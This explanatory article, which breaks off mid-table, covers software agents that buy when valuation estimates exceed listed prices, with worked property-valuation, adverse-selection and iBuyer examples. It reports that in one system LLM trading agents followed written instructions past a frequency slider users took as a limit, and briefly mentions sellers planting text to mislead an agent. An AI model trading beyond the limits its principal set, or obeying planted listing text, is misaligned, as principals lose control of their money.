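# Software agents that trade on the gap between estimated values and listed prices

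## How does a software agent trade on the gap between an estimate and a price?

A trading agent is software that chooses and carries out purchases and sales towards a goal someone has set. It works for a principal, the person or firm whose money it spends. Many trading agents compare the listed price at which a seller offers an asset with a valuation estimate, the agent's calculation of what the asset would sell for or is worth. The gap is the estimate minus the listed price. The agent buys when the gap is large enough, and sells an asset it already owns when that asset trades above the estimate.

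People made this comparison long before computers existed. A car dealer does it when a five-year-old hatchback is advertised for less than the dealer knows it would sell for. Software lets one buyer check thousands of listings this way, and the practice has spread well beyond professional trading firms. Companies known as iBuyers, such as Zillow Offers, used computed values to make quick cash offers for homes. In September 2026 the US broker Robinhood began offering agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models to millions of users, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026).

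### The trading cycle

Zillow, a US property website, publishes computed values, called Zestimates, for about 116 million homes. Its example is a home valued at $260,503. Suppose the owner lists that home at $240,000.

The agent starts by collecting listings and the details it needs to value them. In some markets, the listed price is only a starting point for negotiation. The European AVM Alliance's *EAA Standards 3rd Edition*, an industry standard for property valuation models, describes the sale price as typically lower than the asking price, "sometimes significantly so". This helps buyers who negotiate, but an estimate based on other sellers' asking prices will tend to be too high.

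The agent then estimates the house's value and calculates the gap, here $20,503. It subtracts its costs from the gap: taxes, fees, repairs, interest while it holds the house, and commission on the resale. If these come to $15,000, the expected profit is $5,503. Researchers often neglect this step. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that tested trading agents on the results of their own orders, and only 47 stated transaction costs explicitly. Costs can determine whether frequent trading is profitable. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) recorded a 21-day tournament in which 3,505 accounts, each run by a language model, traded real cryptocurrency for memecoins, tokens that trade mostly on popularity. Each swap carried a 2.3% fee, so a token had to rise by almost 4.8% between purchase and sale for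 the account to break even. Only 16.2% of the accounts finished in profit. The organisers deliberately set a punishingly high fee and periodically eliminated the weakest token, so this figure does not show how agents would perform in ordinary markets.

If a profit remains after costs, the agent decides how much to buy. It has to buy a house whole, so it decides what share of the principal's money to put into one property. It can buy any quantity of shares or tokens, but a large order uses up the cheapest offers and pushes the price up, so the gap between estimate and price is smaller for the last unit than for the first.

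The agent then buys the asset and either resells or holds it. Once it resells, it can compare the resale price with its estimate and update the valuation model before the cycle begins again. An agent that holds an asset for years has to wait that long to make this correction.

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) describes much the same cycle for agents that trade tokens on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. The stages are observe, reason, plan, authorize, execute and verify. If an agent reads a false price at the start, every later stage can work as designed and still produce a bad trade. Pending orders on a public blockchain are also visible, so another program can detect the agent's purchase before it executes, buy first, and sell at the higher price that the agent's order creates.

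### How a program estimates value

For property, the usual tool is an automated valuation model (AVM), a statistical model that estimates a property's value from its recorded features and comparable sales. The *Standard on Automated Valuation Models* (2018), from the IAAO, the professional body for property-tax valuers, sets out the standard methods.

With comparable sales, the program finds recent sales of similar homes and adjusts each sale price for the ways in which that home differs from the one it is valuing:

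value = sale price of the comparable + adjustments

FBCAD's *Understanding the Comparable Sales Report* (2020), a guide from a Texas appraisal district, works through the arithmetic. Suppose living space is worth $80 per square foot. If the home being valued has 1,500 square feet and a comparable has 1,600, the program subtracts 100 × $80 = $8,000 from the comparable's sale price. If the larger house had sold for $250,000, it would count as evidence for a value of $242,000.

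A single comparable is weak evidence, so programs combine several. In the district's fuller example, five comparables give adjusted prices from $235,205 to $262,611. The district adds a weighted average of $251,267 and a separate regression estimate of $286,874, discards the two highest and two lowest of the seven figures, and averages the remaining three to get $254,720. The result depends heavily on which sales the program picks. Most systems pick them using hand-written rules about distance and similarity, though *Retrieval-Enhanced Real Estate Appraisal* (2026) presents a model that learns which sales to pick. When no close match exists, the adjustments grow large and unreliable because, as *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out, straight-line adjustments fit poorly where prices follow a curve.

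Regression on features, which valuers also call a hedonic model, skips the individual comparables. It treats the price as a sum of features, each multiplied by a rate:

value = B₀ + B₁X₁ + B₂X₂ + …

Here each X is a feature such as floor area, each B is its rate, and B₀ is a constant. A program finds the rates that best fit a large set of past sales. The Canadian city of Regina publishes its rates in its *2025 Residential Market Area 1 Valuation Model*. For an imaginary 30-year-old house of average quality, with a condition rating that adds nothing, these rates give the following, in Canadian dollars.

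| Feature | Amount | Rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | $1,819 |
| Living area, average quality | 1,200 sq ft | $113.95 | $136,740 |
| Unfinished basement | 1,000 sq ft | $14.19 | $14,190 |
| Garage | 400 sq ft | $45.68 | $18,272 |
| Age | 30 years × 1,200 sq ft | −$0.76 | −$27,360 |
| Land, neighbourhood 1617 | 5,000 sq ft | $7.57 | $37,850 |
| **Estimate** | | | **$181,511** |

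Regina's model also deducts 20% for a cracked basement, which would cut this estimate by about $36,300, but only if someone has recorded the crack. The European AVM Alliance notes that both kinds of model may assume average condition. An agent that relies on such a model will calculate a gap of $36,300 when the seller has only lowered the price to account for the damage.

The choice of valuation method can create or remove a gap. In the Texas example, the regression alone valued the house at $286,874, and the blended procedure valued it at $254,720. If the owner had listed it at $265,000, an agent using the regression would have rated the house underpriced by nearly $22,000, and an agent using the blend would have rated it overpriced by about $10,000.

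Newer models do not assume a straight-line relationship between a home's features and its price. Modellers often estimate the logarithm of the price, because some features change a price by a percentage instead of a fixed sum. Machine-learning models learn curves and interactions between features from the data. *LLM-Enhanced Multimodal House Price Prediction using Structured, Textual, and Visual Features* (2026) cites a comparison on South Korean condominiums in which a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, was substantially more accurate than classical regression. Zillow uses a neural network. IAAO objects to neural networks because the valuer can no longer show how the figure was calculated.

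Firks, in *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?*, an estate agent's guide for sellers, quotes Zillow's August 2026 median errors of 1.78% for homes on the market and 7.20% for homes that are not. Zillow's estimate for a home on the market draws on the listing itself, and *GenZ* (2025), a paper on combining language models with statistical ones, attributes the better accuracy to the known listing price. An estimate based partly on the listed price will be close to it, so it gives a trader little independent evidence that the price is wrong. The 7.20% is the fairer guide to a model's accuracy without the listed price.

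Estimates for other assets use different inputs. For a rented building, IAAO divides yearly net income by a rate of return taken from the market, so $12,000 a year at 6% gives $200,000. Share analysts do something similar with expected profits. For second-hand goods, the estimate is based on completed sales of the same item. In a prediction market, the estimate is a probability. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and is priced at 40 cents, an agent that puts the chance at 55% finds a gap of 15 cents.

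### Arbitrage and bets

Traders often call all of this arbitrage, which blurs an important difference. In the strict sense, arbitrage is riskless profit from buying and selling the same thing at two prices. Suppose a share is on offer at $50.00 on one exchange while a buyer on another bids $50.06, and trading costs 2 cents a share. An agent that buys and sells at the same moment earns 4 cents. It needs no opinion on what the company is worth. (If only the purchase goes through, the agent is left holding a share, and the riskless trade has become an ordinary one.)

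Buying the $240,000 house is a bet that the estimate is better than the price. Write *G* for the gap, *C* for costs and *e* for the amount by which the estimate exceeds the eventual resale price. Then:

profit = *G* − *C* − *e*

In strict arbitrage, *e* is zero because the resale price is a bid that is already posted. In a bet, nobody knows *e* until the resale, and the trade loses money whenever *e* is larger than *G* − *C*. For the house, *G* − *C* is $5,503, so an estimate 2.1% too high eliminates the profit. Zillow gives its example home an estimated sale range of $226,638 to $307,394. A resale at the bottom of that range would lose $28,362, and one at the top would make $52,394.

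The agent can find the listing first, pay exactly the price it intended and resell promptly, and still lose money, either because the gap was never there or because the market fell before the resale. The strategy can make money over many trades if the estimates are more accurate than the prices and no single loss is ruinous. Fast or flawless execution doesn't show that the estimates are more accurate.

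### Rules, trained algorithms and language models

The simplest trading software follows fixed rules. For example, a program might buy any listing priced 10% below the estimate, up to three a month. The same inputs always produce the same order, which makes the program easy to test. However, it doesn't account for anything the programmer left out, such as a line in the listing about a failing roof.

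In a trained algorithm, the link between market conditions and orders comes from data. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm trades through many rounds and adjusts its policy (the mapping from conditions to orders) so as to collect more reward. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, give the usual objective as the highest expected value of

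R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R is the reward at each step and γ, normally a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The designer's choice of reward shapes everything that follows. Trading systems often use the return divided by the market's volatility, the size of its typical swings. A 2% gain then scores 2 in a market that typically moves 1% and only 0.5 in one that moves 4%, and training favours smaller positions in wild markets.

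An agent built on a large language model (LLM) takes instructions in ordinary language, reads news and listing descriptions as well as numbers, and calls tools to look up prices or place orders. Xia and colleagues describe a loop of perceiving, remembering, reasoning, executing and learning. Such an agent could notice the failing roof, but a seller could also plant a sentence to mislead it, and its output can vary between runs on the same input.

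Fluent reasoning about risk does not guarantee careful position sizing either. In a later system, where agents traded leveraged crypto contracts mostly with simulated money, Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by volatility. The most volatile group was 5.7 times as volatile as the calmest, yet the median leverage, the ratio of a position's size to the money staked on it, was 5.0 in every group. The risk setting chosen by the user did affect leverage. Agents were also required to work out how far the price could fall before the exchange closed their position, but those that stated the figure took positions of the same size as those that did not.

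Real systems mix these types. In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built in which language models write structured reports on companies and the economy, a coordinator turns the reports into portfolio weights, and fixed rules place the orders. Its simulated-money account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, against 14.4% for a fund tracking the S&P 500, though it also fell further along the way. But the account ran on deterministic fallbacks, so the gain is poor evidence for the language models' judgement.

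### Degrees of autonomy

The type of software does not determine how much an agent may do without its owner's approval. An agent that follows a crude rule can be allowed to spend freely from a bank account, while one built on a sophisticated language model may only be allowed to message its owner. Most arrangements fall into one of four levels of autonomy.

- **The agent suggests.** It finds and ranks gaps, and a person places any order.
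- **The agent acts after approval.** It prepares the order, which waits at an approval gate until a person accepts or rejects it.
- **The agent acts within limits.** It trades alone, while ordinary code outside its control enforces hard limits, for example a cap on the size of each purchase or on the day's losses.
- **The agent acts without limits.** It can commit everything in the account.

On a blockchain, the last of these is easy to grant by accident. Algithami explains that a single private key controls an ordinary account, and whoever holds the key can spend everything in it. Newer programmable accounts can check a spending cap before releasing money.

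Users can also easily mistake an instruction for a limit. Both of Barton and colleagues' systems had the same on-screen sliders, including one for how often the agent should trade, so users had good reason to think that slider set a limit in both. In the memecoin tournament, it did. At the lowest setting, insistent written instructions made the agent trade more often but could not push it past what the slider allowed. In the later system, written instructions routinely overrode the slider.

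### Speed and reversibility

How much a mistaken purchase costs depends partly on how quickly the asset changes hands and whether anyone can undo the sale. A house usually takes weeks or months to pass from accepted offer to transfer of title, so an hour's delay for a human check makes almost no difference. In that time an inspection may reveal a cracked basement, and the contract may let the buyer withdraw, though perhaps without getting the deposit back. After the transfer, the buyer can normally get out only by reselling, which means paying a second round of costs and waiting an uncertain length of time.

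By contrast, an order for a heavily traded share executes in a fraction of a second, and exchanges cancel completed trades only in narrow circumstances, such as when the price was obviously wrong. The buyer can resell the share almost at once and at little cost, but only at the new market price, so selling prevents further losses but doesn't recover any loss already made.

Token trades are fast, and Algithami stresses that no one can reverse them once they are on the chain. An agent can easily resell a popular token, but a token that few people want may have no buyer near the price the agent paid. In that case, buying quickly gave the agent no advantage.

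An agent can buy second-hand goods in seconds, but delivery takes days, and the buyer learns an item's true condition only when it arrives. Whether the buyer can then return it depends on the seller, the marketplace's rules and local consumer law. An agent that relies on returns has to check those terms for each listing and include the postage in its costs.

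## When is a low price a bargain, and when is the estimate wrong?

A gap can arise because the seller is asking less than the house is worth, or because the agent has valued it too highly. Often both are true, and the agent can measure only the combined gap. It should expect to keep more of that gap the more accurate its estimates are compared with the listed prices.

### How much of the gap is real

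Write *V* for the true value of a house, *e* for the error in the agent's estimate and *p* for the error in the listed price. Then:

gap = (*V* + *e*) − (*V* + *p*) = *e* − *p*

true discount = *V* − (*V* + *p*) = −*p*

The agent can calculate *e* − *p*, but it wants to know −*p*. It can get from one to the other if both errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), are independent of each other, and average zero. Write s_e and s_p for their standard deviations, which measure how large the errors typically are. The economists Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) give the standard rule for two normal variables in an appendix to *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*:

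expected X, given Y = mean of X + [Cov(X, Y) / Var(Y)] × (Y − mean of Y)

Cov, the covariance, measures how far two quantities move together, and Var, the variance, is the standard deviation squared. Here X is the true discount and Y is the gap, and both have a mean of zero. Because *e* and *p* are independent, the covariance is s_p² and the variance of the gap is s_e² + s_p². So:

expected true discount = gap × s_p² / (s_e² + s_p²)

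The agent should expect a fraction of any gap to be real, equal to the share of the variation in gaps that comes from mispricing. If estimates and prices are equally accurate, that fraction is half.

Suppose a software agent values a house at $300,000, the owner lists it at $275,000, and s_p is $10,000. Trading costs are 6%. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) gives roughly that figure for estate agents' fees in an ordinary US sale. The table compares two valuation models that both show this $25,000 gap.

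| | Less accurate model | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| s_e | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Share of the gap that is real | 20% | 80% |
| Expected true discount | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Trading costs | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| **Expected profit** | **−$13,000** | **$2,000** |
| Chance of any profit | 7% | 67% |
| Listings with a gap at least this large | 13% | 1.3% |

The less accurate model produces about ten times as many apparent bargains, so a principal who judges agents by the number of opportunities they report will tend to pick the one using the worse model. To cover $18,000 of costs, an agent using the more accurate model needs a gap of $22,500, which about one listing in 45 would have. With the less accurate model, it needs a gap of $90,000, which about one listing in 35,000 would have.

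Real models can be less accurate than either. Zillow reports a median error of 7.20% for homes not on the market. If the errors are normally distributed, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about $32,000 on a $300,000 house. With s_p still at $10,000, the $25,000 gap implies an expected discount of only about $2,200. This figure is slightly too low, because Zillow measures its errors against sale prices, which also contain errors.

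Nobody can measure s_p directly because true value is unobservable. An agent with a record of completed trades can still estimate the fraction by comparing the gap on each purchase with the gain on resale, adjusted for market movements. If gaps of $25,000 have typically yielded gains of $5,000 before costs, the fraction is 20%.

### When the assumptions fail

A model's errors may not average zero. If the more accurate model runs $10,000 too high on average, the agent should subtract $10,000 from the gap before applying the fraction. The expected discount is then 80% of $15,000, or $12,000, which no longer covers the costs. Owners may also tend to ask more than their homes are worth. If they ask $10,000 too much on average, the expected discount under the less accurate model falls from $5,000 to −$3,000, so the house is probably overpriced despite the gap.

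The errors may also be related. If *r* is the correlation between them, the fraction becomes:

(s_p² − *r* s_e s_p) / (s_e² + s_p² − 2*r* s_e s_p)

For the less accurate model, a correlation of 0.5 between its errors and the owner's makes this fraction zero, so the gap doesn't help predict the discount. At 0.8 the fraction is minus one third, so a house that looks $25,000 underpriced is on average about $8,300 overpriced. This could happen if the owner and the model both rely on a neighbour's unusually high sale price and the model gives it more weight.

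Large errors are often more common than in a normal distribution, because records contain mistakes. Suppose the more accurate model's s_e is $5,000 for 98% of houses but $50,000 for the other 2%, where someone has entered the wrong floor area or failed to record that an extension was demolished. A $25,000 gap then still implies an expected discount of about $19,100. A $50,000 gap implies only about $2,500, because a gap that large almost always comes from a bad record. An agent that buys more as the gap grows will therefore spend the most on houses with the least accurate records.

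Finally, s_p depends on the seller. An owner who has lived in a house for 20 years and knows about its cracked basement might misprice it by $3,000. An executor who has barely been inside might misprice it by $20,000. With the less accurate model, a $25,000 gap implies an expected discount of about $550 if the owner is selling and $12,500 if the executor is.

### Why the largest gap disappoints

An agent that scans thousands of listings buys where the gap between estimate and price is largest, which is also where it is most likely to have greatly overestimated the value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. The overestimate grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts it at an average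 of 0.85 standard deviations with three equally good options and about 2 with 30. If an agent with an s_e of $20,000 looks at 30 correctly priced houses, the one that looks most underpriced will therefore seem about $40,000 too cheap, on average.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which combines each estimate with what the agent already knew about how such values are spread. The gap formula is an adjustment of this kind. It can change which house the agent prefers as well as whether it buys. For example, suppose s_p is $10,000. If an unusual farmhouse has a $30,000 gap and an s_e of $20,000, its expected discount is $6,000. The expected discount is larger, at $8,000, for a standard flat with a $10,000 gap and an s_e of $5,000.

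The adjustment only works if the agent has a realistic idea of how often prices are wrong. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that some of the bias remains when the assumed spread of true values is too wide. With an s_e of $20,000, an agent that believes s_p is $20,000 when it is really $10,000 will expect $12,500 from the $25,000 gap instead of $5,000. The expected disappointment falls as the true values move further apart, as Smith and Winkler confirmed in a 2007 correction to their figures. This makes sense because a large real bargain is hard to confuse with an overestimate.

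The winner's curse is a version of this problem that arises when many buyers compete for one asset. *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* (Capen, Clapp and Campbell, 1971) described it among oil companies bidding for drilling rights. If three agents each make an unbiased estimate of a house's value with an s_e of $20,000, the highest estimate will be about $17,000 too high on average. If each agent bids its estimate, the one that overestimated most gets the house. The gap formula alone does not correct for this, because it does not account for every rival being willing to pay less. A bidder has to estimate what the house would be worth if its own estimate were the highest. A house that has been on the market for months calls for similar caution, since other buyers have probably looked at it and declined.

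### When the seller decides whether to accept

In the cases so far, the owner names a price and the agent decides whether to buy. When the agent makes the offers, the owner decides whether to sell, and the owner usually knows more about the house than the agent does.

Suppose houses worth $280,000, $300,000 and $320,000 are equally common and look identical to the agent. Each owner knows what their house is worth and accepts any bid at or above that value. The agent's best estimate for every house is $300,000, which is right on average.

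| Bid | Houses the agent gets | Average value | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $320,000 | All three kinds | $300,000 | −$20,000 |
| $300,000 | $280,000 and $300,000 | $290,000 | −$10,000 |
| $290,000 | $280,000 only | $280,000 | −$10,000 |
| $280,000 | $280,000 only | $280,000 | $0 |

No bid makes a profit, even before costs. Cutting the bid from $300,000 to $290,000 doesn't help, because the owners of houses worth $300,000 won't sell at that price and the agent is left with the cheapest ones. Because of this adverse selection, the estimate is too high for the houses the agent buys, even though it is unbiased across all houses.

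Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* that adverse selection can destroy a market. In his model, owners know the quality of their used cars, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at one price. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so both could gain from the sale of any car. But at a price of *p*, owners only offer cars of quality *p* or below. The average quality of those cars is *p*/2, which is worth 3*p*/4 to a buyer, less than the price. This is true at every price, so nobody trades.

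Housing differs from Akerlof's model in ways that make trade easier. The worst house in the example is still worth $280,000, whereas the worst car in Akerlof's model is worth nothing. Buyers can also pay for inspections, or write contracts that make the seller cover hidden defects. Akerlof himself noted that guarantees, brand names and professional licences reduce the problem. An agent that skips the inspection to make an offer within hours is closer to the position of Akerlof's buyer. In *Flip Flop* (Kiger, 2021), the finance professor Amit Seru explains that an algorithm's average price may thrill the owner of a flawed home, while the owner of an excellent one wonders why the offer is so low.

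### Sellers who pay for speed

Some owners will accept less than their house is worth in exchange for a quick and certain sale. They may have a job waiting in another city, or need the money to complete a purchase. Suppose every owner in the example would accept $15,000 less for such a sale. A bid of $285,000 attracts the owners of both the $280,000 and the $300,000 houses. These are worth $290,000 on average, so the agent makes $5,000 on each purchase before costs. A bid of $265,000 attracts only the owners of the $280,000 houses, so the agent buys half as many but earns more in total, because it makes $15,000 on each.

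At the higher bid, the discount that sellers accept for speed has to exceed the $10,000 that the agent loses through selection. Buchak and colleagues found that sellers to iBuyers accepted about 3.6% less than comparable homes sold for. On a $300,000 house that would be $10,800, leaving a margin of $800. The iBuyers also charged fees at least comparable to an ordinary estate agent's, which helped cover their other costs.

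The trade becomes less profitable if only some owners are in a hurry. Suppose half of them would give up $15,000 and the others would give up nothing. Hurried owners of both kinds of house still accept the $285,000 bid, but patient owners accept it only for the $280,000 houses, where it exceeds what they think their homes are worth. The agent's average profit falls from $5,000 to about $1,700.

Slow resale worsens adverse selection. In Buchak and colleagues' model, a house that takes longer to sell costs the intermediary more to maintain, so the intermediary has to bid less. The lower bid drives away owners of good houses, and the share of bad ones among its purchases rises. An agent therefore cannot treat liquidity and adverse selection as separate deductions from the gap.

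Share dealers face the same balance between customers who know more than they do and customers who simply want to trade. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) models a dealer who posts a bid, at which anyone can sell, and an ask, at which anyone can buy. The dealer has no trading costs, doesn't mind risk, and faces enough competition to keep expected profit at zero. Even so, the ask is higher than the bid, because some customers have inside information. The dealer loses money to them and recovers it from customers who trade for other reasons, such as needing cash.

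In one of Glosten and Milgrom's examples, a share is worth either $1 or $11. If the two values are equally likely, and customers without inside information are equally likely to buy or sell whatever the quotes, the dealer breaks even with a bid of $5.50 and an ask of $6.50 when 10% of customers are insiders who know the true value. With 20% insiders, the break-even quotes are $5 and $7. In another version, ordinary customers become less willing to buy as the ask rises, and Glosten and Milgrom found that with 30% insiders there could be no ask at which the dealer broke even.

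In the model, the dealer bids what the share would be worth on average, given that somebody has just chosen to sell it at that price. An agent that buys houses should likewise base its bids on the value of the houses whose owners would accept. This is harder for the agent, because the dealer knows how common insiders are and revises the quotes after each trade. The agent has to guess how many owners know about hidden defects, and may buy dozens of homes before the first resale shows that the guess was wrong. Acceptances arrive sooner than resales, so if owners start accepting more often than usual, the agent should suspect that its bids are too high.

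### Why is the other side willing to trade?

Suppose that nobody has a practical reason to trade, and that people differ only in what they know. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, trade and common knowledge*, proved that no trade should then take place. Their theorem has four main premises:

- Before the new information arrives, nobody can gain from trade without making someone else worse off.
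- Traders dislike risk, or are at least indifferent to it.
- They agree on how to interpret evidence, even if they started with different beliefs.
- It is common knowledge that the trade is possible and that everyone involved is willing to make it. Each trader knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on without end.

One of their examples shows how the reasoning works. Ann and Ben consider a $1 bet on an event that has a 50% chance overall. Ann wins if it happens. A clue numbered from 1 to 5 changes the odds:

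| Clue | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | 80% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 20% |

The clue is 3. Ann knows only that it is 3 or 4, so to her the event is two-thirds likely. Ben knows only that it is 2 or 3, so to him it is one-third likely. Each thinks the bet is favourable, so both will accept if they reason no further.

Now suppose each also thinks about when the other would refuse. If the clue were 5, Ann would know it and refuse. So if Ben knew only that the clue was 4 or 5, he could infer from Ann's acceptance that it was 4, which is bad for him, and he would refuse too. Ann can therefore work out that if Ben is willing to bet, the clue cannot be 4. It must be 3, so the event has an even chance and she doesn't have the advantage she seemed to have. Ben can reason in the same way about Ann, and if either of them is even slightly averse to risk, they won't bet.

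Some of these premises clearly fail in real markets. People sell houses because they are moving, divorcing or short of money, so buyer and seller can both gain for reasons unrelated to information. Traders also make mistakes, and they know that others do. But the theorem is still a good reason for an agent to ask, before it buys, why the other side is willing to sell at this price. If the seller is a homeowner who needs to move next month, the answer is reassuring. Reassuring answers are harder to find in a prediction market, where fewer people need to sell. If an agent puts an event's chance at 55% and someone offers the contract at 40 cents, the seller may be betting for fun or hedging a loss elsewhere, but may also know something the agent doesn't.

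Milgrom and Stokey recognised that if nobody can profit from private information, as their result implies, it is unclear why anyone collects it or how it gets into prices. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) traces the difficulty to the assumption of rational expectations, under which every trader can already calculate the equilibrium price. A theory built on that assumption does not explain how prices form, so it gives no way to tell when they will be wrong.

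### Why some mispricing remains

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, traders can pay to learn part of what an asset will return, or save the money and infer what they can from the price. Nobody would pay for information that the price already revealed in full. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal none of it, and it would be worth someone's while to start. The market can therefore settle only where prices reveal some of the information and are still wrong by enough to cover what traders pay for research.

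They also calculated how wrong. Let ρ² be the squared correlation between the price and what the informed traders know, so that 1 − ρ² is the share of their knowledge that the price fails to reflect. When some traders buy information and others don't:

1 − ρ² = [exp(2*ac*) − 1] / *n*

Here *c* is the cost of the information, *a* measures how much traders dislike risk, and *n* measures the quality of the information. *n* is the variance of the part of the return that research can reveal, divided by the variance of the part that it can't. If *n* is 1 and *a* × *c* is 0.05, the price fails to reflect 10.5% of what informed traders know. Halving the cost of information reduces this to 5.1%. The formula does not include the random buying and selling that hides informed trades, because more of it makes research more profitable and draws in just enough new informed traders to cancel its effect on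 prices.

This supports trading on gaps, but only for an agent whose research is better or cheaper than its competitors'. It also implies that a tool that gives everyone good, cheap valuations will shrink the mispricing its users hope to exploit.

The model fits shares better than houses. It assumes that many traders deal in one asset at one price, and that they have learned from long experience how that price relates to the asset's return. Each house is different, and an owner's pricing mistake can last until a buyer notices it. Trading costs also let small mistakes persist. If buying and reselling a house costs $18,000, a trader can't profit from one priced $10,000 too low. The price is still wrong, but only someone who wants to live in the house can benefit.

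### Being right too early

An agent can identify a real mispricing and still lose money if the price moves further from true value before it recovers. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, show that this can happen even in a trade that looks riskless. They imagine identical contracts on German government bonds that trade at DM240,000 in London and DM245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and deposits DM6,500 with the two exchanges. If the Frankfurt price then rises to DM250,000, the exchange there demands another DM5,000. The two prices will eventually meet, but a trader who can't find the money has to close the position at a loss before then.

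The danger grows when traders manage other people's money. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, specialists know an asset's true value, but the investors who fund them see only past returns. In a scaled version of their numerical example, the asset is worth $100 million in total. Nervous sellers have pushed its price down to $90 million, even though the specialists have invested all $20 million of their funds. The sellers then become more pessimistic and the specialists lose money, so their investors withdraw some of what remains. The price falls to about $76 million, and the specialists' funds shrink to about $16 million. Buying at the new price would return 31% once the price recovered, compared with 11% before, yet the specialists have to sell part of their holding.

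The investors in the model are acting reasonably, because a loss is evidence of both bad luck and a lack of skill, and they can't tell which explains it. Real markets are harder than the model in one respect, since nobody knows the true value and the price may never return to it. They can also be easier, because a principal who has invested spare savings, without borrowing, can wait.

A software agent's own safeguards can lead it into the same trap. The price in the example falls by 15%, so a hard limit that closed any position after a 10% loss would have forced a sale just as the expected return was rising. The same limit would also have made an agent sell an asset that it had overvalued from the start. When the limit takes effect, the fall in price looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, someone has to check the estimate against evidence that the agent did not use when it bought.

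## What happened when companies let algorithms buy houses?

iBuyers, which make quick cash offers based on an AVM and then resell the homes, have met all of these problems with real money. Between 2014 and 2018, a handful of them built a small business this way in a few US cities. Zillow expanded the same business much faster and closed it in November 2021, after overpaying for thousands of homes. Opendoor, an older rival, is still buying.

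### Where the money came from

Buchak and colleagues studied sales from 2013 to 2018 in five places where iBuyers were active: Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County, near Atlanta. They combined deed records, which give the buyer, seller and price of each house, with tax assessments and estate agents' listings. iBuyers often trade through companies with names such as OD Arizona D LLC, so the researchers traced these companies to Opendoor, Offerpad, Knock, Zillow and Redfin. They found about 6,000 iBuyer purchases and 7,400 resales, among more than 900,000 other transactions.

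To see whether iBuyers paid less than other buyers, they compared homes with the same recorded features that sold in the same zip code and quarter:

log(sale price) = β × (1 if the buyer is an iBuyer, otherwise 0) + features + local effect + error

Here β is roughly the percentage difference in price when an iBuyer is the buyer. The estimate was −3.6%, a discount of about $9,000 on an average home. In a corresponding regression for resales, iBuyers sold for about 1.6% more than other sellers, or $4,000. Together, the discount and the premium produce a gross spread of about 5% between purchase and resale.

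The resale premium is good evidence that the discount was not simply due to iBuyers buying worse homes, because a flaw such as a noisy street should lower the resale price as well as the purchase price. iBuyers did not seem to be renovating the homes either, as their listings mentioned renovations less often than ordinary sellers' did. They also did not rely mainly on a rising market. Their annualised gross return was 6.6 percentage points higher than that of other owners of similar homes, and about 5 of those points came from the spread. But house prices were generally steady or rising in these years, so the data don't show how the business would perform if prices fell.

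Selling directly to an iBuyer saved owners an average of 91 days on the market. In return, they accepted the 3.6% discount and, at Opendoor, paid a fee of about 7.5%, compared with 6% or less for an estate agent. On a $250,000 home, the discount and the extra fee add up to about $12,750.

The spread is not the iBuyer's profit, because it excludes fee income and the cost of wages, interest, repairs and property taxes.

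### Easy homes in busy markets

A home's recorded features and local price trends explained over 80% of the price variation in sales involving an iBuyer, and 68% in other sales. Buchak and colleagues take this as a sign that iBuyers price by algorithm, while other buyers also respond to things that no database records, such as the view or the state of the house next door. Some of the difference probably comes from the homes themselves. iBuyers mostly bought fairly new houses on modest plots, and the prices ordinary buyers later paid for them were also unusually easy to predict.

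iBuyers clearly avoided homes that were hard to value. The researchers fitted a regression to sales from 2006 to 2012, before any iBuyer existed, and worked out which kinds of home it priced badly. They then looked at which homes iBuyers bought later. When a home's expected pricing error was 10 percentage points higher, the chance that an iBuyer bought it was 0.79 percentage points lower. The average chance over the whole period was only about 0.6%, so such a home had almost no chance of attracting an iBuyer. iBuyers bought nothing at all from the quarter of homes that were hardest to price.

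The companies also earned their lowest returns on the harder-to-price homes they did buy, which is stronger evidence of adverse selection than their avoidance of such homes. If the pricing errors were random and owners knew nothing the companies didn't, these homes would produce more big gains and more big losses, but about the same average return. The lower average suggests that owners were accepting the offers that were too high.

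Slow-selling homes cost more to hold, so iBuyers avoided them too. They bought no homes with less than a 20% chance of selling within three months, although the owners of such homes have the most to gain from an instant offer.

### Why the business stays small

To find out what was holding iBuyers back, Buchak and colleagues built a model of a housing market. Owners who want to move can list their home or sell it to an iBuyer, which completes the purchase in 15 days. Half of them are impatient, for instance because they have a new job elsewhere. About 11% of homes need a repair that the owner knows about and an ordinary buyer would discover through an inspection. The iBuyer gets only a quick, imperfect signal of whether the home is good or bad, and it chooses a price *p* to maximise the average value of:

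chance that the owner accepts × (value of the house to the iBuyer − *p* − repair cost)

The chance of acceptance depends on *p* and on what the owner knows, so a lower price worsens adverse selection.

The researchers set the model's main parameters to reproduce what they had seen in 2018, including the iBuyers' market share, their discount and the time homes took to sell. Then they changed one condition at a time.

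| Condition | iBuyers' share of sales |
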